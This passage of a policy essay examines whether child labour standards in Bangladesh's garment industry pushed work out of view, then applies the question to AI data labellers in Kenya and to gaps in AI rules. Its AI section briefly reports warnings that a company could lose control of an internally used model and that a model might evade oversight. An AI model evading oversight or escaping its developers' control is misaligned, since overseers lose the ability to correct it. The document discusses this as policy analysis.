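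Congressional votes give more direct evidence about motives. *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, by Doepke and Zilibotti, cites 1996 research by Krueger showing that legislators from districts with many unskilled workers were less likely to vote for labour standards, although those workers would gain most from protection. This suggests that protecting unskilled workers was not the main reason for supporting the standards, but it does not rule out protectionism, since unions can influence legislators outside their members' districts.

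Critics also objected that the United States had no right to set rules for other countries, whatever its motives. Kelleher's legal case against the bill rested on this objection. Harkin replied that he wanted to stop foreign manufacturers from "imposing their standards on the United States". His 1997 version partly addressed the objection by covering only industries that broke their own country's child labour laws, though American officials would still have judged whether they had.

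The motives behind the pressure also don't show whether it helped, since a selfish campaign could get children into school and a sincere one could put them on the street.

### How an export standard could weaken support for a general ban

Foreign pressure might also delay reform by changing what local workers have to gain from it. Countries that have eradicated child labour did so partly through their own laws, so its long-run effect may depend on whether pressure makes such laws more or less likely. Pressure might seem to make them more likely, since families whose children earn less have less reason to oppose a ban. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that the opposite is more probable, in five steps:

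1. Children and unskilled adults do similar light work in export factories, so child labour holds down adult wages.
2. Unskilled workers whose own children are at school would gain from a ban on all child labour, because their wages would rise and they would lose no child's income. Unskilled workers whose children work would lose more than they gained.
3. A foreign standard removes children from export factories but not from the rest of the economy. The children move to family farms, where they weed and tend small animals while adults do heavy work such as ploughing.
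4. The children now help the adults instead of competing with them. If the government then banned all child labour, some adults would have to take over the weeding, so adult wages would rise less than before and might even fall.
5. The workers who would have campaigned for a ban now have little reason to do so.

*International Labor Standards and the Political Economy of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) illustrates a simpler version of the model with numbers. This version does not divide farm work into heavy and light. All adults work in the export sector, and the standard moves every working child out of it. The table shows each family's income before school costs, in units of an unskilled adult's wage when there are no restrictions.

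| Family | No restrictions | After a general ban | Export standard in place | After a general ban on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, child at school | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unskilled, child at work | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Skilled, child at school | 2.66 | 2.46 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Without restrictions, unskilled parents with a child at school make up 52 per cent of adults. They would gain 5 per cent from a ban, so a majority supports one. With the standard in place, they would gain nothing from a ban at first, and every group opposes it. The standard itself initially raises unskilled workers' wages, but this gain fades because a smaller pay advantage for skilled workers leads fewer parents to pay for schooling.

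A ban would still raise unskilled wages by 24 per cent in the long run, whether or not the standard came first. But that gain would come two generations later, along with a lower reward for the education these parents are giving their children.

The longer study adds economic growth. At the start, 45 per cent of unskilled parents send their children to school. Growing demand for skilled workers raises the share above half by the fifth period, when these parents vote in a ban. If foreign countries impose an export standard in the second period, child labour falls at once, but the parents never vote in a ban and the child labour rate stays above 10 per cent.

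Each period in this model is a generation, so if a generation lasts 25 years, the standard prevents a ban that would have come 75 years later. In the meantime, children born into unskilled families from the third period on are better off than they would be with no restrictions. The standard harms children only in comparison with the later ban, so the model offers little support for the claim that pressure makes children worse off within a few years.

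### What the model assumes, and how far the evidence supports it

Doepke and Zilibotti assume that people judge a ban by its effect on their family's finances, and that unskilled workers have enough political power to get one passed. They admit that in countries with weak unions, local business may block a ban that most workers want, and that foreign pressure could then strengthen reformers. Bangladesh in the 1990s looked more like this case. The BGMEA kept trade unions out of the monitoring teams. The law already barred young children from factories, so reformers mainly needed it to be enforced.

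The model also requires the export industry to employ a lot of children. If enough adults do light work in the rest of the economy to take over all the children's jobs in export factories, the two groups swap places, and neither wages nor support for a ban changes. Garment factories employed only about a third of one per cent of Bangladesh's working children, so under the model a standard for garments should have had almost no effect on national support for a ban. The model fits better where exporters employ a large share of child workers.

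Labour unions were usually the main force behind child labour laws in countries that are now rich, which is consistent with the argument's claim that workers want less competition from children. But this history does not show that foreign standards weaken unions' interest in such laws. Doepke and Zilibotti's simulation cannot show this either, because they chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Abman and colleagues' study of trade agreements measured work and schooling, not political support.

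A direct test would compare countries whose exporters came under pressure with similar countries whose exporters did not. Researchers would need to record when each country passed or tightened its general child labour laws, whether unskilled workers supported those laws, and how much the country spent on inspections outside export industries.

The known record in Bangladesh shows no clear sign that reform stopped. In 1993, the year of the largest dismissals, the government set up a commission on labour law. Existing laws could be read as setting the minimum working age anywhere from 12 to 16, and the commission proposed defining a child as anyone under 14 in all of them. In 2022 the government added local tailoring to its list of hazardous jobs. Nobody knows whether these steps would have come sooner without foreign pressure.

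Doepke and Zilibotti support some forms of outside pressure. When they simulated a policy equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on child labour in every sector, the general ban came two generations earlier than with no intervention. They suggest tying foreign aid to child labour across the whole economy, although this would require monitoring family farms. They also favour paying parents to keep children in school, which increases the number of families who would gain from a ban.

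Two American senators, Robert Kerrey and Charles Grassley, proposed something similar in 1999. Their bill offered more access to the American market to countries that ratified the ILO's minimum-age convention, which covers much more than exports. The International Labor Rights Fund, an American campaign group, concluded in *New Senate Bill on Child Labor is Problematic* (1999) that the bill was unlikely to help children. Edmonds and Shrestha later found that minimum ages often went unenforced, which gives some reason to agree, since a government could have ratified the convention, gained the market access and changed little.

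### Money and programmes that followed the pressure

Foreign attention also brought resources that the model leaves out. The United States, Italy and Norway helped pay for the project in the garment factories. The U.S. Department of Labor records that by 2000 the ILO was planning work against the worst forms of child labour in other formal and informal sectors in Bangladesh, along with a regional programme against child trafficking. Rugmark's schools took in street children and children from industries that did not export. If such programmes reach enough children outside the export sector, they can offset the effect Doepke and Zilibotti describe.

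It is unclear how much of this money the garment campaign brought in, since the ILO and UNICEF also worked on child labour in many countries that faced no boycott. Some help was also local. The Bangladesh Independent Garment Workers Union opened schools that gave free books and hot lunches to children who had lost garment jobs.

Children in later years were much less likely to work in Bangladesh's export factories, probably more because owners feared losing foreign customers than because of the country's laws. Whether this improved the children's lives depends on how many went to school instead of taking other work, which nobody has measured.

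Mother Jones reported in 1999 that newer campaigns tried to link bans to follow-up programmes, and that the year before, Pakistani carpet manufacturers had adopted a plan similar to the Bangladeshi one.

Even a large benefit to later children would not have made up for what the dismissed children lost, because they were different children. Direct payments could have compensated the first group. Paying 50,000 dismissed helpers their full wage of 500 taka a month would have cost about $7.5 million a year, or 1 per cent of what the United States spent on Bangladeshi clothing in 1993.

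## Whether AI standards could move risky work out of view

Rules and campaigns aimed at artificial intelligence (AI) also cover only some work, so they could move work the way pressure on garment factories did. The closest parallel is with people who label data for AI companies and remove violent posts from social media, some of whom lost their jobs after press reports and lawsuits. The parallel is looser for companies that develop AI. For example, a rule for models on public sale might leave the same models in use inside the company with nobody checking them.

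### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

AI systems learn partly from examples that people have labelled, such as street photographs in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. Technology companies buy much of this work through contractors. One such contractor was Sama, an American firm with a large office in Nairobi, Kenya. It began labelling data for Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2017, and from 2019 it also employed people to review Facebook posts. According to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, such workers earned $1.50 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker.

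Moderators watched killings and the sexual abuse of children. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that 81 per cent of 144 Sama moderators who were clinically assessed showed severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Those who felt ill may have been more likely to be assessed, so the share among all moderators could be lower.

In 2022 *TIME* magazine reported low pay, trauma and alleged union-busting at Sama, and a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Meta. In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop moderating for Facebook. It blamed the economic climate, according to TIME's *Sama and Meta are co-defendants in a Kenyan lawsuit*. The news site Context reported that about 200 people would lose their jobs, though Sama would keep labelling data for Meta. The moderators told the German broadcaster DW they believed Sama had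 dismissed them for trying to unionise and for complaining about conditions. They also said they were blocked from applying to Majorel, the contractor that took over the work.

If outside pressure caused these dismissals, it did so without a new law. The news agency AFP reports that Kenya has no law regulating data-annotation work. But some of the pressure came from the workers themselves, who went to court, whereas the children in Dhaka had no say in the campaign that led to their dismissal.

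Meta then moved the work to Ghana and kept the contractor and location secret, according to *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025), an article from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London. Moderators there said they could not tell even their families who they worked for. The contractor was Teleperformance, a French company that had bought Majorel. According to the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, lawyers who visited the workers called the conditions the worst they had seen in six years, though they were also preparing to sue. Teleperformance replied that it offered a wellbeing programme and base pay of more than double the minimum wage.

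The Ghanaian office employed about 150 moderators. Compared with the 200 jobs cut in Nairobi, that would be a leakage rate of 75 per cent, but the two figures may not cover the same work. The link to the Kenyan lawsuits also rests mainly on timing. This is still the best-documented case in the AI industry of work moving out of view after public criticism.

The closure of Remotasks in 2024 is weaker evidence. Remotasks was a website on which people did small labelling jobs for the American company Scale AI. CBS News reports that it shut in Kenya in March 2024, as workers there started to complain publicly. Its email to users gave no specific reason, as Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, found. Two other facts suggest that the complaints were at most part of the reason:

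- Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan in the same month, according to Gold, a technology journalist.
- The payment company AirTM had told workers in December 2023 that it was investigating money earned through Remotasks. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, describes how it then froze accounts and sent the money back to Remotasks.

### The end of Sama

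In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's workers were labelling intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses, including scenes of people undressing and having sex. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a worker who used the name Grace said that Meta had stopped sending tasks by about midnight on the day the report appeared, and that a search began for whoever had spoken to the journalists.

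On 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people because Meta had ended the contract. The Next Web reports that they had six days' notice. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to keep the work. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, called the decision retaliation. Grace's account of the empty task queue is the most direct evidence that the newspaper report mattered, but it is one worker's recollection.

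Meta could replace Sama fairly easily. Arends cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI and found that five large technology companies together used at least 30 of them. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of cutting ties instead of correcting the harm. Nike faced a similar choice in Sialkot, where thousands of adults lost their jobs because it dropped a football maker.

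By November Sama was closing down altogether, according to a letter it had sent to its creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Former moderators who win in court may therefore find little money left at Sama, which makes it more important whether Meta is also liable. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

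### What the workers lost

The value of a Sama job is better established than the value of a garment job in Dhaka, because two economists ran an experiment. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar divided 1,115 young applicants for Sama's training course at random. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, summarises the results:

- Applicants who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower.
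- Women in that group earned 60 per cent more.
- Applicants who got only the training had gained nothing in pay or employment after two and a half years.

The job therefore caused the difference, and most workers were probably worse off after losing it. But earnings do not measure how watching violent footage affects moderators, so some may have been better off leaving.

Former Sama workers still earned more than the comparison group, although people who leave a job are not a random sample. They also left one at a time, while Sama was hiring. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same month. When Sama dropped a contract with OpenAI in 2022, most of the three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid work within the company, and the rest lost their jobs.

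No study has traced the people dismissed in 2026. The closest evidence is a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, described in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The Data Labelers Association, which helped run the survey, said that many dismissed workers planned to try other platforms or leave Nairobi.

The survey's findings on working hours resemble the response that the subsistence theory predicts. People who worked for several platforms worked far more than the average of 45 hours a week, and some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, said the pay was so low that people had to work a lot to get by. But the survey did not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show that anyone worked longer because Meta had left.

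Four months before the redundancies, Dosunmu and Waithira (2025) reported in *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* that some Kenyans were already doing less visible work for Chinese AI companies. Supervisors ran these jobs through WhatsApp groups and posted daily rankings. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, American companies face growing scrutiny in Kenya while the Chinese subcontractors face little. Dismissed Sama workers may have taken such jobs, but Chinese demand would be enough to explain them without any pressure on Meta, just as demand from poor customers explains the workshops in Keraniganj.

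Publicity had a better result in Colombia. After journalists reported on low pay and surveillance among TikTok's moderators there, a deputy labour minister began investigating their employer, again Teleperformance. TBIJ (2023) reported that the company then signed an agreement letting its Colombian workers form a union.

Kenya's government has been keener to keep the contractors. In a petition summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 tech workers allege that the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also say a senior politician confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless a bill passed. If so, this was a threat effect in reverse, in which fear of losing employers made the government less willing to protect workers.

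### Children who label data

Some data workers are children. Niamh Rowe (2023), in the *Wired* report *Underage Workers Are Training AI*, interviewed four people in Pakistan and Kenya who had joined labelling platforms as minors, although the platforms required workers to be at least 18. One of them, a Pakistani who had started at 15, said he had reviewed accounts of rape and murder.

For a 15-year-old, such work is child labour only if it is hazardous. Reviewing accounts of rape probably counts as hazardous under the treaties, but a household survey would probably miss it unless the child worked very long hours.

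Nobody knows how many children do data work. As with sewing at home, no inspector sees who is doing it, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* shows that some people work through other people's accounts. There is no sign that standards elsewhere pushed these children into data work. Rowe's main interviewee began during the pandemic, when he was stuck at home.

### What rules for AI developers cover

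Rules for companies that develop AI are mostly meant to protect the public from the most capable models, which might act against their developers' wishes or help someone make a weapon. Each kind of rule covers a particular sector, and some risky work falls outside it.

| What triggers the rule | Work it may leave out | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Internal use, in which a company uses a model in its own work without releasing it | Companies use unreleased models, but nobody has shown that release rules are the reason |
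| The amount of computing used in training | Capable models trained with less | Such models exist because training methods have improved |
| Operating or selling in a particular country | Development and use elsewhere | Data work has moved between countries; for leading developers there are threats and predictions |

In AI, as in the garment industry, failing to cover risky work is different from pushing it out of view. A standard that leaves out internal use is incomplete, but it backfires only if it increases risky internal use.

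### Models that stay inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, warns that AI capabilities could grow quickly without outsiders knowing. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. They may give such a model wide access to their own systems and use it to develop its successors. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that a company could lose control of such a model or gain a dangerous amount of power from it. These warnings are predictions based on how companies work and what they stand to gain. Apollo also has an interest in stricter rules, which would require the kind of testing it does.

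A release rule could make the problem worse by delaying release. Suppose a company normally uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, and the rule requires four more months of tests. If the company keeps using the model during the tests, unsupervised internal use triples to six months. Whether this increases the total risk depends on the type of danger. Customers can't use an unreleased model to write malicious software, but the model could still damage the company's own systems.

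The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. An explanatory passage in the act also excludes a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether writing the code for a company's next product counts as essential. Once a model is on the market and the act classes it as posing systemic risk, the developer must also assess risks that come from its development, which narrows the exemption.

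California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers' internal use of their own AI models. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their most heavily trained models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

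The California law mainly requires disclosure. No official has to approve a model before staff start using it, and the public does not see the summaries. Some developers have also adopted voluntary rules, which they can change themselves. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

AI companies could now realistically keep some models for internal use only. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that staff are debating whether to do this with future models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

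This is evidence that powerful models are where there is less regulation, but not that a law is the reason. The employees say they are concerned that the models are hard to control. A company that holds back a dangerous model for that reason is doing what a release rule is meant to achieve, but that leaves open who checks how its own staff use the model.

### Thresholds based on computing

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them. Both California and the European Union use the number of calculations used to train a model. California's law applies above 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. The number is fairly easy to calculate, and it used to be a reasonable guide to a model's ability.

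The number of operations used to train a model has become a worse guide to its capabilities as training methods have improved. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. If Anthropic counts operations as the California law does, those models fall outside the law's definition, and its rules on internal use don't apply to them. They could still be above the European threshold.

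A fixed threshold covers less each year as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount fell to a quarter every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 after one year, and would fall below the European threshold in about 20 months.

Better methods save money regardless of the law, so these models are not evidence of displacement, just as children who already worked in Bangladeshi farming were not. Displacement would mean a developer had deliberately trained a smaller model to stay under a limit. Kaplan's figures do not show that, and he still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

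Lawmakers can reduce the gap by adding other criteria. The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or number of users. But measuring abilities requires access to the model, and counting users would miss a model that only the developer's staff can use.

### National rules and a ban on AI imports

The third concern is that strict rules in one country will favour developers in another. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan activist, told CBS News that when people push for workers' protections, companies close and move to a neighbouring country. Meta's moderation work moved similarly, although to Ghana, on the other side of the continent.

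Leading AI developers are harder to move than labelling offices because they depend on a few specialists, on investors and on computing sites that take years to build. They also want to sell in large markets, whose rules apply to them wherever they are based. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI stayed after the act became law. This is a reason to treat such warnings as bargaining until a company moves, although a single case does not show that no company will leave.

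The proposal closest to the Harkin Bill would use trade to deal with countries that have weak rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors suggest an international body that would set standards and certify countries, in three steps:

1. The body checks whether a country's own government properly regulates civilian AI. It certifies countries rather than companies.
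2. Member countries ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI went into making them.
3. They also restrict exports of what AI developers need, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

The model comes partly from civil aviation, where a country that fails to oversee its airlines can lose access to other countries' airports. Like the Harkin Bill, the proposal would punish a careful company for the conduct of other companies in its country. Both would also be hard to enforce at the border, because a product designed with unregulated AI may look the same as any other, just as a shirt sewn by a child does.

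But it covers much more than the bill, because a government seeking certification would have to regulate AI made for its own citizens as well as for export. This resembles Doepke and Zilibotti's suggestion to tie aid to child labour across the whole economy, and it avoids their main objection to export standards.

The remaining gaps are military AI, which the proposal leaves out, and countries that can do without certification. The United States had great influence over Bangladesh because it bought more than half of the country's garments. A large country with its own chips and customers could refuse to join, and its developers would have fewer foreign partners who could see what they were doing. Many minimum-age laws go unenforced, and the same could happen to AI laws in certified countries unless the certifying body checked enforcement as well as legislation.

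### How well the backfire argument fits AI developers

The backfire argument starts from the premise that employers can dismiss child workers cheaply. In Dhaka, replacing them would have cost less than 1 per cent of the industry's American sales. An AI developer that withholds a model, however, gives up the income from selling it, so it will usually prefer to meet a release standard. But if a model is worth more as a research tool than as a product, a rule that applies only to release gives its developer one more reason to keep it internal.

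The third step barely applies to developers, because a company has no family to feed. If a rule makes a risky activity less profitable, a company will normally do less of it, and a company short of money can cut spending or turn to investors. A company that fears falling behind its rivals may still take risks by rushing its internal research while it waits to release a model. That is a reason to apply the same rule to its competitors, rather than to give it money, which is what a poor family needs. The third step applies to data workers as it did in Bangladesh. One of them, Grace, earned about $230 a month and said it was never really enough.

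AI standards also differ from child labour bans in who is at risk. A ban is supposed to help the child, so it fails if she ends up in a worse job. The dangers of advanced AI fall largely on people who neither work for the developer nor share its profits. The developer's losses therefore count against a standard, but the standard still achieves its purpose if it reduces the total danger to other people.

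A rule with partial coverage can still reduce that danger considerably, even if some risky work moves to places it doesn't cover. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 per cent. If a rule made nine of them completely safe but doubled the risk at the tenth, the chance would fall to 2 per cent. The tenth company would have to become almost ten times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, and real rules make no company completely safe.

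Finding the work should also be easier than it was in Bangladesh. The largest AI computing sites use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images, while a sewing workshop fits in a back room. Few companies can pay for such sites, whereas the garment exporters' association had some 2,500 member factories. But an inspector can't tell from outside which model is running at a site or what it is doing. In that respect, internal use of a model is more like the work of children whom managers hid inside the factory than work that moved to another workshop. Checking it requires access to the company's staff and records.

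Before adopting an AI rule, a government could assess where risky work might move, much as UNICEF proposed a child-impact assessment for sanctions. To find out afterwards whether the rule had moved work out of view, the government would need to know when each company's staff began using a model, how widely they used it, and when the company released it. If staff used models for longer before release, but only models covered by a new release rule, the rule would be a likely cause. A similar increase across all models would probably have other causes.
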